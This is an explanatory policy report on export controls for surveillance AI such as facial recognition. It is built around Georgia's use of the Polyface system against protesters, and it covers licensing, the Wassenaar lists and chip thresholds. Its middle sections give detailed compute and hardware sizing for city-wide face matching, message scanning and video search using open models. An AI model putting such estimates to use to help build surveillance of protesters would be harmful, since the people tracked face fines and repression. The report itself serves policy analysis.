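# Controlling the spread of surveillance AI that runs on ordinary hardware

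## Surveillance AI and how export controls work

Surveillance AI is software that identifies, tracks or profiles people from images, sound, text or records. Facial recognition is the main example. Most of this software is narrow AI, meaning a model built for one kind of task, such as matching faces. It runs on commodity hardware, the chips, cameras and computers that distributors sell openly in large numbers. Police forces use it to look for suspects and missing people, and some also use it to find and punish protesters. Governments that want to keep it from forces that do this have mainly used export controls, which are laws that require a company to get the state's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad.

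Georgia is one of the better documented cases. After a disputed parliamentary election in October 2024, the government suspended talks on joining the European Union, and crowds began to gather every evening outside the parliament on Rustaveli Avenue in Tbilisi. The authorities used water cannon and rubber bullets and made at least 486 detentions in November and December. When the protests continued, they began fining protesters. *Seen and Silenced*, a June 2026 investigation by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, follows a lecturer it calls Nino. In March 2025 a court summoned her for blocking a road two and a half months earlier, and at the hearing she watched surveillance footage of herself trying to cross it. The fine was 5,000 lari, about €1,620. Five months later she lost access to her bank accounts. She paid the fine through crowdfunding and no longer goes to the Rustaveli protests.

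The software is Polyface, from the Moscow company Papillon. Georgia's interior ministry first bought it in 2013 and has signed six contracts for it. AlgorithmWatch compared the tender papers and the maker's documentation with footage from the cameras, and worked out three ways the ministry may use the system. Polyface can move by itself from face to face in a live feed, pausing on each long enough to get a usable picture. An officer can steer a camera, zoom in on one person and search for that face immediately. The system can also raise an alert when it detects someone on a watchlist, which stores the face data of people it is told to look for. Names come from civil registry photographs. The 2018 contract let 30 officers search at the same time, a limit that the 2024 contract removed.

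Those papers establish the ministry's capabilities, but the evidence of how it has used them comes mostly from lawyers. The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association, in a statement carried by InterPressNews, said that pictures from facial recognition cameras are typically the only evidence in road-blocking cases, and that fines had reached 2 million lari by 18 March 2025. Defence lawyers told Human Rights Watch (2025) that courts never question the officers who claim to recognise people in the footage; one teacher owes 365,000 lari for 73 alleged road-blockings. Georgia Today's *Georgia Plans Nationwide Facial Recognition Network and New Anti-Drone Defenses* (2026) reported that a state minister, Mamuka Mdinaradze, announced facial recognition cameras for the whole country in July 2026. Mdinaradze called it "ridiculous" to suggest that Russia's security services could reach Georgians' data through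 Polyface.

It is harder to say how much the software itself thinned the crowds. Over the same months, the authorities raised the road-blocking fine tenfold, banned face coverings, seized the funds that had been paying protesters' fines and then made road-blocking a crime. The people AlgorithmWatch interviewed blame all of these together. The cameras let the authorities enforce the penalties against people no officer had stopped in the street, and without the penalties the cameras would have frightened far fewer people.

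### What the software does

Facial recognition starts with a detector that finds a face in a picture. A neural network then turns the face into a face template, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. Templates from two pictures of the same person are designed to be similar. The software scores how alike two templates are and reports a match when the score passes a threshold the operator sets.

The software then uses the face for either verification or identification. In verification it compares the face with one template, that of the person someone claims to be, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. In identification it compares the face with every template in a collection, which may be a watchlist of a few hundred people or a register of a whole population. *The Militarization of Technology* (2025), a paper by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International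 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that verification tends to be more accurate because people know about the scan and cooperate, while identification often relies on footage shot at a distance.

The gap widens as the number of comparisons grows. The expected number of false matches is roughly M × N × p, where M is the number of faces scanned, N the number of templates searched and p the chance that two strangers' templates match. If p is one in a million, a phone that compares one face with one template will almost never open for a stranger. Scanning 20,000 marchers against a watchlist of 500 takes ten million comparisons and produces about ten false alerts. Searching for one marcher in a register of three million photographs returns about three wrong people alongside the right one. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the people sought. Someone has to choose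 among the candidates, so it matters a great deal that Georgian courts do not question the officer who does.

But mistakes are only part of the harm. Nino was in fact on Rustaveli Avenue, and a more accurate model would have served the ministry better. A licensing official can therefore learn little about the risk of repression from a seller's assurance about error rates.

Surveillance AI also includes gait, voice, emotion and licence-plate recognition. Gait recognition identifies people by their body shape and the way they walk, which is useful when a face is covered or too far away. Voice recognition makes a template from a recording, so that police can search for one speaker across many intercepted calls. Emotion recognition guesses a person's mood or intention from their face or voice. Its scientific basis is weak because people who feel the same thing do not reliably show it in the same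 way, but police can still act on its wrong guesses. Licence-plate recognition is the simplest of these technologies. A camera reads the characters on a plate and logs the time and place, and with enough cameras the logs show where a car has been.

Software can also sort messages and posts by topic, author or attitude to the government, far faster than human readers can. In October 2026 the London campaign group Privacy International published its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, which gives social media monitoring a chapter alongside facial recognition, the extraction of data from seized phones, mass interception and spyware. Spyware and interception equipment collect material that AI increasingly sorts. The group found that both democracies and autocracies use these tools to stifle dissent.

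Much of the power of surveillance AI comes from combining separate tools and records. Georgia's ministry asked in 2024 for the ability to search images taken from social media. Giorgi Lubaretsi, a Georgian cybersecurity expert, told AlgorithmWatch that once the system has identified someone at one protest, it can find that person in recordings of every other protest and show when they arrived and how long they stayed. Police can then search for a person's attendance and act on it months later.

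### An export licence from start to finish

If a European company wants to sell a watchlist system to a foreign interior ministry, the company is the exporter. The ministry is the end user because it will operate the system, even if a local reseller signs the contract. The system is a dual-use item, which means goods, software or technology with both civilian and military or security uses. Some of it may be shipped physically, but the software will probably be downloaded and the training given by video call. Lawyers call these exports intangible transfers, and customs officers never see them.

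An exporter first checks the control list, a published list of technically described items that need a licence. Each entry usually describes an item by measurable properties, such as a speed, a frequency range or a function, so that an engineer can tell whether a product falls under it. Software can also be controlled because its maker "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI pointed out in 2026 that states differ in how strictly they read that phrase, and that software already in the public domain is generally exempt. The exemption matters for surveillance AI because good face-matching models are free to download.

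If no entry fits, the sale can usually go ahead without a licence. The main exception is an end-use control, often called a catch-all, which requires a licence for an unlisted item because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with it. The older catch-alls cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and military use in countries under an arms embargo. In 2021 the EU added one for some surveillance tools that may be used for internal repression. An exporter that knows its product can check it against a list, but applying a catch-all requires knowing the customer or waiting for a warning from the authority. Bromley and Maletta observe that many developers of facial recognition may not know that export rules apply to them.

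If the sale does need a licence, the exporter applies to the licensing authority, which in most countries is an office of the trade or economics ministry. The application describes the item, the price and the end user, and often includes a signed statement from the buyer about the intended use. Officials check it against what they know of the buyer, sometimes with advice from diplomats and intelligence services. For weapons, EU governments must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for internal repression. Bromley (2017), in *Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-surveillance Technology*, found that the place of human rights in dual-use licensing was much less settled, because those controls were mainly meant to keep people from building weapons.

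The authority can refuse an application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. Conditions may restrict use to a named police unit, forbid resale, limit the number of cameras or users, or require the exporter to report back. Bromley and other specialists also call these limits on use after delivery "end-use controls". The term can therefore mean either a reason for requiring a licence or a restriction written into one.

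Licence conditions exist to prevent diversion, the passing of an exported item to a user or a use that the authority did not approve. Eto Buziashvili of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gave AlgorithmWatch an extreme example: when the Taliban took over Afghanistan, they inherited biometric systems built by the United States and used them to find Afghans who had worked with the Americans. Georgia is a harder case because the ministry that bought the Polyface software also used it. Unless a licence had ruled out searching for protesters, an inspector would have found no violation. An official judging the first sale on the buyer's record would also have had little reason to refuse it, since in 2013 Georgia had lively public protest and hoped to join the EU, which made it a candidate ten years later.

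### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Control lists would do little if every country wrote its own, because buyers would shop where the list was shortest. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996, maintains two common lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use items. Members revise both every year, usually at a December plenary, and a single state can block any change because changes need consensus. The lists are not legally binding. Each member, according to the WTO, applies them through its own legislation and at its own discretion, and each decides alone whether to grant a particular licence. The EU turns the agreed changes into a regulation for its member states. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September on an update that included decisions from 2025 and added some advanced computing chips.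 States may also go further than the common lists, as the United States has long done by controlling some police equipment on its own.

Members first added surveillance technology to the dual-use list in 2012 and 2013, when they listed certain interception equipment and items connected with spyware. Facial recognition has no entry. The arrangement's guidelines advise against listing items in general commercial use, and facial recognition is widely used commercially, for example to unlock phones. Russia, Papillon's home country, is a member and has reportedly vetoed entries for other new technologies. China is not a member, and OC Media, a news site covering the Caucasus, reported that the cameras on Rustaveli Avenue are Chinese-made.

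### Why chip controls miss it

The best-known export controls on AI apply to chips. They use performance thresholds to target the processors that companies install by the thousand in computing clusters to train and run the most capable general-purpose models. The thresholds work because these models need a lot of computing power and few firms make the chips.

Face matching needs very little computing power. A developer trains the model once, on hardware that a university department could afford, and after that each new face takes a fraction of a second to process on an ordinary graphics card or a chip inside the camera. Comparing face templates, which are short lists of numbers, takes even less computing, and one standard processor can compare millions in a second. Reading licence plates also takes less computing than face matching. Reading messages is a partial exception because police may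 want a large language model, but smaller models that anyone can download do much of that work too. Georgia's ministry bought Polyface nine years before the United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022. Lowering the thresholds far enough to cover such systems would put office computers and game consoles under licence.

### What a control might be for

How far governments can slow the spread of an AI tool that any police force can run on ordinary equipment depends partly on their goals, which officials do not always state.

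The most ambitious aim of export controls is denial, which means keeping the tool from the abusive force altogether. Its success depends on foreign availability, or whether a refused buyer can get an equivalent from another country. In Georgia, the ministry's recognition software was Russian and its cameras were Chinese, so a refusal in Brussels or Washington would not have kept it from getting either.

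Export controls can delay a purchase more easily than they can prevent it. Georgia's protests were largest in December 2024, and by the following March lawyers had counted 2 million lari in fines. If the ministry had still been looking for a supplier that winter, its officers would have had to identify protesters largely by hand, and the movement might have had a year to win something. A year's delay is worth much less to a minority under permanent surveillance.

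A control can also make surveillance more expensive. Nino guessed that the police could once actively monitor perhaps 2,000 people, and that they can now track even an "insignificant" person cheaply. She is right that cheaper tracking lets the police follow more people. If a ministry has to pay middlemen, or use a weaker model and hire staff to check the candidates it returns, it can afford to pursue fewer people.

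Finally, a government may want to keep its own firms out of the abuse, whatever the buyer does next. This aim is the easiest to meet and verify because the exporters are subject to the government's own laws, but it can conflict with the other aims. A firm that keeps selling under strict conditions might be able to withhold an upgrade if the police begin targeting protesters. If the firm stops selling there, the upgrades will come from a supplier whose government may not care how the police use them.

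## Choosing which part of a surveillance system to control

A police force can assemble a facial recognition system from several suppliers, as Georgia's did with Russian software and Chinese cameras, so officials who want to restrict these systems have to decide which part should require a licence. According to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department's July 2024 draft control on facial recognition named cameras, data storage, processing computers and face-modelling algorithms as the major components. A system also needs chips inside the cameras, training data for the model, a watchlist, software to connect the parts, and people to install and maintain it.

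A part is a good target for control if it has few suppliers and buyers cannot easily replace it. It also helps if shops, airports and phone makers do not need the same part, and if customs officers can recognise it. No part meets all four conditions, and the parts that customs officers can recognise do worst on the other three.

### Cameras

Surveillance cameras would be hard to control. Dozens of firms make them, most send video in standard formats that other firms' software can read, and car parks and warehouses use the same products. International tariff codes group them with other video cameras, so customs officers can count shipments but can't tell from the codes who will use the cameras. Controls on new cameras also wouldn't affect the ones many cities have had for years.

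Picture quality still matters a great deal. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) reports that the best algorithms miss only 0.13% of people when searching for a border photograph among 12.4 million visa photographs. That figure comes from tests by the US standards institute NIST of algorithms that developers submit. On a research collection of surveillance video, the best published models ranked the right person first only about 73% of the time, from a list of just 202 people. Police may gain more from lowering their cameras and improving street lighting than from buying a better model.

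### What the servers have to do

Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras on busy streets, each picking up five faces a second. The servers must then turn 5,000 faces a second into templates. Kim and colleagues report that IResNet101, a widely used face network, needs 24.19 billion operations per template. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *WebFace260M*, list a network of the same type at 12.1 billion, apparently because they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. If the two are counted separately, computing the templates takes about 120 trillion operations a second.

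The servers must then search the watchlist. A template is usually 512 numbers of four bytes each, so ten million templates fill about 20 GB. To compare two templates, the software multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, which takes about 1,000 operations. Comparing one face with ten million templates takes about 10 billion operations, so searching for 5,000 faces a second adds about 50 trillion operations per second.

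Software avoids a memory bottleneck by collecting a few hundred faces and comparing them all in one pass through the 20 GB list, which adds a delay of a fraction of a second. A server that reread the whole list for every face would have to move 100 TB a second, roughly a hundred times what a graphics card's memory can deliver.

Decoding video and detecting faces add to this computation. Graphics cards have separate circuits for decoding, but the detector has to process whole frames, including those with nobody in them. If it uses 20 billion operations per frame and checks five frames a second from each of 1,000 cameras, it adds 100 trillion operations a second. Detecting small faces in high-resolution video would take more. Kim and colleagues note that commercial vendors sometimes run several recognition models together, which also adds computation.

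That makes about 270 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory, at about 36 trillion, but no program reaches the rated speed for long. Kim and colleagues report a measured speed of about 640 templates a second on a consumer card of this kind, with a model slightly heavier than IResNet101. That works out at 16 trillion operations a second, a little under half the rating. At the measured speed the city needs about 17 cards, eight of them for the templates. They would fit in three servers, and a customs officer would see what looked like an ordinary order for gaming hardware.

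Most of the assumptions behind this estimate err on the high side. Tracking software can follow one person through a clip and make a single template instead of dozens. Smaller models reduce the computation further. Kim and colleagues cite a model 60 times smaller than a standard network that scored 99.55% on an easy benchmark, compared with the standard network's 99.83%. *PocketNet* (2021) describes face models with under two million parameters, compared with 55 million for the large network used to train them. Faster models can be much less accurate on harder pictures, though. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), one algorithm from the Japanese company NEC made templates much faster than another NEC algorithm but missed twenty times as many people.

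Police forces also wouldn't search all ten million people for every passer-by, because even with a false match rate of one in a million, the city's operators would get 50,000 false alerts a second. Live cameras check faces against lists of hundreds or thousands of people, which takes almost no computing power. The full register is useful for looking up one photograph at a time, which also takes little computing power. ROC, an American vendor, reports that its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds in a NIST test on modest hardware. False matches will limit what the police can do with the system long before a shortage of computing power does.

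### Camera chips and the US threshold

The servers may not need to make templates, because a chip in each camera can do it. The city's 120 trillion operations a second come to 0.12 trillion per camera. A chip that performs 4 trillion eight-bit operations a second would use 3% of its rated speed on this work. It would also have to run the detector.

US chip controls measure performance with a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

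TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second, the 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working with. The Commerce Department rewrote chip entry 3A090 in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then the entry has covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and it can cover data-centre chips from 1,600 if they pack that performance into a small enough area of silicon. CustomsMobile, which republishes US regulations, still showed TPP as the measure in August 2026.

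The camera chip above performs 2 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second at eight bits, so its TPP is 2 × 2 × 8 = 32, or 1/150 of the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch an iPhone 15 Pro, which has a TPP of about 280. *FaceLiVT* (2025) reports the speed of its face recognition model on that phone. Camera makers can buy from several chip designers in China, Taiwan and the United States. When US restrictions cut off manufacturing for HiSilicon, Huawei's chip unit, in 2020, many camera makers switched to other suppliers.

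Server cards are closer to the threshold. The RTX 3090 has a TPP of about 2,300. Its successor, the RTX 4090, reaches about 5,300, and Nvidia made a slower version of it for China. But *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reported at the time that the 2023 rule also exempted consumer chips, and a police force can buy a few more of the slower cards. With 16-bit numbers, the whole city's 270 trillion operations a second amount to a TPP of about 4,300. One chip just below the threshold could do all of this work at its theoretical peak, and two or three could in practice.

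The US government has since become more willing to allow sales of chips well above that line. In January 2026 the Commerce Department ended its presumption of denial for exports to China of certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing applications case by case if the seller meets a set of conditions (Federal Register, 2026). One H200 has more than three times the peak performance that this imaginary city needs.

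### Models that anyone can download

If the hardware is out of reach, a control could instead apply to the recognition model, the part that lets a camera network find people, but these models come from many suppliers. *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*, a 2020 article in the trade publication Biometric Update, counted 221 algorithms from 150 organisations in one NIST test, and seven of the top ten came from China. In 2024, the same publication's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* reported a first entry from an Indian firm and a newcomer from Dubai among the top five in several categories.

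A buyer that no vendor will serve can use a free model. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested seven open-source models against a commercial system that forensic examiners use. The test set showed 4,991 computer-generated people in passport photos, CCTV stills and simulated surveillance video. On the stills, the best open model beat the commercial system, with an error score of 0.115 against 0.127, where 0 is perfect and 1 means the result gives an examiner no information. On video, the commercial system was slightly ahead, at 0.347 against 0.362.

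Neither system did well on video. With the threshold set to wrongly match one pair of strangers in a thousand, both missed about 44% of true matches. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) gives the usual government requirement as missing under 5% at that false match rate. The commercial system missed 17% even on the stills.

The comparison is limited because it rests on synthetic faces, simulated cameras and one unnamed product, and better products probably exist. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* describes commercial algorithms as generally more accurate than academic ones and better suited to large databases. Kim and colleagues also find that the best NIST results usually come from industry, with the leading academic models close behind. A model that Zhu and colleagues trained on a public collection of 42 million faces came third among 430 NIST entries.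 The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top results in NIST's identification test, which is the relevant kind of test for searching a register.

NIST's tests rely heavily on mugshots, visa pictures and border photographs, so a model's lead there is better evidence of how it will perform at airports than at protests. On IJB-C, an academic set of mixed photographs and video, the free model that did best in Geradts' test finds 97.82% of true matches, and *LVFace* (2025), which led an academic ranking that March, finds 98.06%. A police force that could not buy the best commercial model would therefore lose some accuracy on good photographs and perhaps very little on images from the street.

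A weaker model can also do harm by matching the wrong people. On CCTV and video, every system Geradts tested produced false matches for South and Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces at two to three times the average rate, and almost none for European faces. A police force in South Asia with a poor model would miss more of the protesters it was looking for, but it would also question more people who had not protested.

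General-purpose models are another source of face recognition. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) tested 38 of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, against two dedicated face models, and some came close to the dedicated models. Figures collected by Kim and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models work best as a starting point for further training. CLIP, a free image model from OpenAI, averaged 82.6% on five standard face tests with no training on faces and 90.8% after further training on pictures of 1,000 people. A comparable model trained only on those 1,000 people got 70%, while a larger one trained on four million faces got 95.7%. So a ministry without a large face collection can still make a usable model, regardless of how export law treats code that is already public.

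### Training data and the watchlist

A developer needs surprisingly little to train a face recognition model from scratch. Zhu and colleagues compiled four million celebrity names, downloaded 260 million pictures through a search engine, and used software to filter them down to 42 million faces of two million people. By 2022, nearly 400 research groups had asked for access to the dataset.

One training run passes over the data about 20 times, and each pass takes roughly three times as much computation per picture as making a template. Training on 42 million face pictures therefore takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about six days on eight RTX 3090s. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is over 100,000 times as many.

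Withdrawing a dataset does not undo this. Microsoft no longer offers MS-Celeb-1M, one of the early large collections, because the people in it had not consented. In November 2026, however, Geradts could still test a model trained on a cleaned version of it. Synthetic faces are also becoming a substitute for real ones. Kim and colleagues report that a model trained entirely on generated faces averaged 92.0%, against 94.8% for the same network trained on a similar number of real faces.

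The buyer usually supplies the watchlist. Georgia's ministry matched faces against its own civil registry, which no foreign supplier could have withheld. A ministry that switches vendors needs new face templates, because one model's templates don't work with another model, but it can make them if it has kept the photographs. At 640 photographs a second, one gaming card can process ten million in under four and a half hours.

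The exception is a face database that a private company has built and does not give to its customers. The largest known one reportedly holds 50 billion faces, according to Kim and colleagues, and would take up about 100 TB at the template size used above. A company that sells searches of such a database can cut off a customer immediately, and the customer would struggle to rebuild the database.

### Messages and video

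The computing argument is strongest when police want to recognise faces and weaker when they want to analyse text. Large language models, which can summarise a conversation or judge its tone, do about two operations per parameter for every token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run it, may have 8 billion parameters. At eight bits per parameter, it takes up about 8 GB, fits on a gaming card and needs about 16 billion operations per token.

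If police seize a phone with 20,000 messages of 50 tokens each, the model would read them all in about 17 minutes at the card's measured speed on faces. One server could handle the phones from a night of arrests. Small models make more mistakes in slang and in languages with little text online, and an officer would still have to check what they flag.

Reading every message in a country of ten million people who each send 40 a day would require the same model to process about 230,000 tokens a second, which would take some 230 cards. Police can avoid needing most of those cards by filtering the messages first. A text classifier with 110 million parameters, the size of models that have been free to download since 2018, can process them all on three or four cards. If it passes on one message in a hundred, the larger model needs two or three more cards. All of this still fits in one server, though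 the filter will miss anything its designers did not think to look for.

Video takes the most computing power. A model that describes pictures in words may turn each frame into about 500 tokens, so processing one frame a second from 1,000 cameras would take some 500 gaming cards, or perhaps 20 H200s. Chip controls could have some effect on a purchase of that size if the buyer cannot rent the chips abroad. But here too, another method needs less computing power. An image model such as CLIP can convert each frame into a list of numbers using about 160 billion operations, so about ten cards can handle the whole city. An officer types "man carrying a red flag", and the software finds the frames whose numbers are closest to those of the words. The large model then has to process only a few hundred frames.

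The largest open-weight models need more than a gaming card. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 340 GB even when compressed to four bits per parameter. It fits on a server with eight data-centre chips, which are above the US threshold. A police force would want a model this large to build a case file on one person from many kinds of records, and a single server could produce a great many of these files. Chip controls can therefore make it more expensive to read everything, but they have much less effect on a force that already knows whom it is interested in.

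### The software that joins the parts, and the people who run it

Software between the cameras and the officer's screen chooses the clearest frame of each face, applies the match threshold, raises alerts, connects to the civil registry and records who searched for whom. Buyers find this software harder to replace than a model because a new vendor has to connect its product to the ministry's databases and retrain the officers, which can take months. Many firms sell such software, including those that offer complete systems.

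Police and civilian customers buy the same general product. SIPRI describes BioSurveillance NEXT, which the company Herta markets to police, sports venues, shops and public transport. But a shop has no use for a link to the national identity register, or for a tool that lists every demonstration a person has attended. A control on those functions would affect few civilian customers, and those functions are the part of the system that an official has the best chance of describing narrowly.

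The skill of the people who set up the system also matters more than a list of components suggests. By default, the commercial system in Geradts' test ignored small faces and so found no face in 22% of the images. Changing one number cut this to 3.3%. An adjustment that compares each score with the scores of 600 other faces cut missed matches on video from 53% to 30%, although it made the results less trustworthy on real surveillance images. None of the open models in the test beat its nearest rival by as much. The methods are public and Geradts has published the code, so a good local engineer can learn them, but a ministry without one will probably depend on the vendor.

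Maintenance keeps buyers dependent on their suppliers. A face recognition model that a ministry installs this year will still match faces in ten years, but the software around it needs updating sooner as cameras, operating systems and databases change. If the supplier of Polyface had been under a licensing authority's jurisdiction, the authority could have reviewed its decision at each of the Georgian ministry's six contracts. It is uncertain how long a police force can manage after a supplier leaves, and Russia since 2022 is the largest test.

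Vendors can also build limits into the software, such as a cap on the number of cameras or users. *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU* (van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, concluded that buyers can generally get round such technical measures. A cap is most likely to hold if the software must contact the vendor's server to keep working, but a security ministry may refuse to buy on those terms.

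Customs officers will see almost nothing of the software, the tuning or the updates, but paperwork can contain evidence of them, as the tender papers did in Georgia. A licensing officer would learn more from an exporter's contracts and support records than from a customs declaration for a crate of cameras. The joining software and the services around it are the most promising target for a government that mainly wants to delay an abusive force or keep its own firms out of the abuse.

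| Part | Suppliers and substitutes | Shared civilian trade | Visible to customs | What speaks for controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Dozens of makers; easy to swap | Very large | Yes, but not their use | Little; picture quality matters, but many cameras are already in place |
| Camera chips | Several designers in three countries | Very large | Rarely, once inside a camera | Almost nothing; TPP of about 32 against a threshold of 4,800 |
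| Servers and graphics cards | Few chip designers, many resellers | Very large | Yes, but orders are small | Little for faces; more for reading all messages or describing all video |
| Recognition model | At least 150 developers by 2020; free models close to commercial ones | Large | No | The best models do better on good photographs |
| Training data | Anyone can collect or generate it | Large | No | Almost nothing |
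| Watchlist | The buyer's own records | None | No | Little, except for private face databases that the supplier keeps |
| Joining software | Many vendors; months to replace | Large for the general product, small for police functions | No, but contracts show it | Police functions are specific enough to describe |
| Installation and tuning | Local engineers can learn it | Moderate | No | Strong effect on accuracy; vendor staff have to take part |
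| Maintenance | Usually only the original vendor | Small for police systems | No | Repeated chances to review, refuse or withdraw |

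## Drafting a list entry: the record on spyware and network surveillance

The Wassenaar states have already tried to describe surveillance tools precisely enough to put them on a control list. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote entries for equipment that intercepts mobile phones, systems that run spyware, and systems that search a country's internet traffic. The phone entry caused little argument. The United States took more than eight years to bring the spyware entry into force, and the internet entry is so narrow that American officials expected it to cover few products.

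### From the Arab uprisings to the control list

In 2009 journalists reported that Nokia Siemens Networks had supplied one of Iran's main mobile operators with a lawful interception system, which an operator uses to pass customers' communications to the authorities. Bromley recounts that the government reportedly combined data from the system with other sources to identify opposition activists, who were later unlawfully detained and tortured.

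The Arab uprisings of 2011 produced much more evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), the researcher Tim Maurer's testimony at a Washington briefing, describes how the archives of fallen governments revealed their trade in surveillance technology. Companies in Europe and North America had sold it to security agencies from Gaddafi's Libya to Bahrain. Most of this evidence proved only that an agency owned a system. Bromley notes that investigators found it extremely difficult to link a system to a particular abuse.

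Control lists already covered some of these tools by accident, because the tools used encryption. Britain had applied the encryption rules to at least one spyware product by 2012. But encryption has little to do with what makes spyware dangerous, and plenty of harmless software uses it.

In December 2012 the Wassenaar states added mobile interception equipment to their control list. These devices, often called IMSI catchers, pick up phone signals from the air, so police can identify the phones in a crowd or listen to calls without asking the phone company. The American version covers equipment "designed for the extraction of voice or data, transmitted over the air interface". It also covers devices that only collect phone and subscriber identifiers, certain jammers, and equipment that detects any of these. Two exclusions protect network operators and the engineers who develop or make mobile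 equipment, who are the obvious lawful users. Bromley found no significant debate about the entry, probably because few other people had a lawful reason to own one of these devices.

Britain and France, which critics had particularly blamed for allowing sales to authoritarian governments, each submitted a proposal. All 41 members agreed in December 2013 to add the spyware and internet surveillance entries. Maurer saw this as a precedent that brought human rights into the arrangement, but the official reasoning was about security. According to Bromley, the reason given in the spyware proposal was that such tools "may be detrimental to international and regional security and stability". A future entry may need a similar argument, because it is unclear whether the arrangement's mandate lets members list something on human rights grounds alone.

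### What the spyware entry covers

The entry depends on a definition of intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's built-in protections. The software must also extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy protection and software for tracking lost devices.

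In its 2013 wording, the entry covers systems, equipment and software for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it. It does not control intrusion software itself, but it does cover the technology for developing it. In export law, "technology" means know-how such as designs and technical help.

In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a 2015 paper for the digital rights group Access, Anderson used leaked catalogues and manuals to work out what this meant for products from FinFisher and Hacking Team. FinSpy, the program that FinFisher's customers plant on a target's phone or computer, meets the definition but is not controlled. The entry does control the console on which an officer manages targets and reads their data, the servers that collect the data, and a USB device that infects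 a computer when plugged in. It also covers a box inside an internet provider's network that inserts spyware into files as customers download them. In Turkmenistan this box gave the authorities access to all of the country's international internet traffic.

The entry leaves out the spyware itself because copies of it end up with its victims. If the program needed a licence, a dissident who crossed a border with an infected phone would technically be exporting it, and an antivirus company would need permission to send a sample to a colleague abroad. Police can do little with the program without a console or server.

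The exemption for publicly available software also covers products on open sale, if buyers can install them without much help from the seller. This exempts Metasploit, a tool that security staff use to test networks, but also cheap spyware. Blackshades cost $40 for unlimited use, while FinFisher cost at least €1,170 per target. Groups linked to governments have used Blackshades and a similar product, DarkComet, against dissidents. Anderson accepted this gap because such products succeed mostly because of the attacker's persistence and the victim's poor security.

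The control on know-how was the most troublesome part of the entry. The drafters had left intrusion software itself off the list but included the knowledge needed to write it. A researcher who explains how to get past a phone's defences may be describing how to build such software, and the explanation is the same whether it goes to the phone's maker or to a spyware company. Anderson replied that an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, is neither a delivery system nor a console. On that reading the entry does not cover the trade in exploits, and Anderson urged licensing authorities not to interpret it that broadly.

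### The American draft of 2015

EU countries have applied the entries in the agreed wording since 1 January 2015. The United States usually adopts a Wassenaar change in about six months, but this time it took 17 months just to publish a proposal, which was open for comment for two months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau, which runs dual-use controls for the Commerce Department, wrote that the entry included penetration testing products, which security teams use to find weak points by attacking their own networks. It counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers as controlled know-how. It proposed to deny licences by default for any item that had or supported "zero-day exploit capabilities", the ability to use a flaw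 unknown to the software's maker. Mass-market software would have lost its exemption, and applicants would have had to hand over source code on request. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, warned clients of "relatively stringent" licensing and much narrower exceptions in *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*.

The bureau wrote that it did not know how the rule would affect business, and it asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments, and much of the criticism concerned three ordinary activities.

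The first was reporting a flaw. Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a hole in a German company's software and writes a short program to prove it. The company needs to know how the program works to fix the hole. Under the draft, the researcher would probably have needed a licence to explain the program to the company.

Penetration testing raised a similar problem, because a testing firm takes its tools to clients in other countries. The bureau expected to issue broad licences to some types of customer, but the firm would still have had to apply and wait.

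Large companies also worried about sharing information among their own staff. US rules treat giving controlled know-how to a foreign national as an export, even if both people work in the same office. A security team with members in several countries might therefore have needed licences before discussing an attack in progress. The bureau promised to look favourably on most transfers to American companies and their subsidiaries, but even a favourable review would be little help to a team that had to respond overnight.

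Google, Cisco and Symantec opposed the draft, and some groups that had campaigned for controls shared their concern. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* warned that the text lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research.

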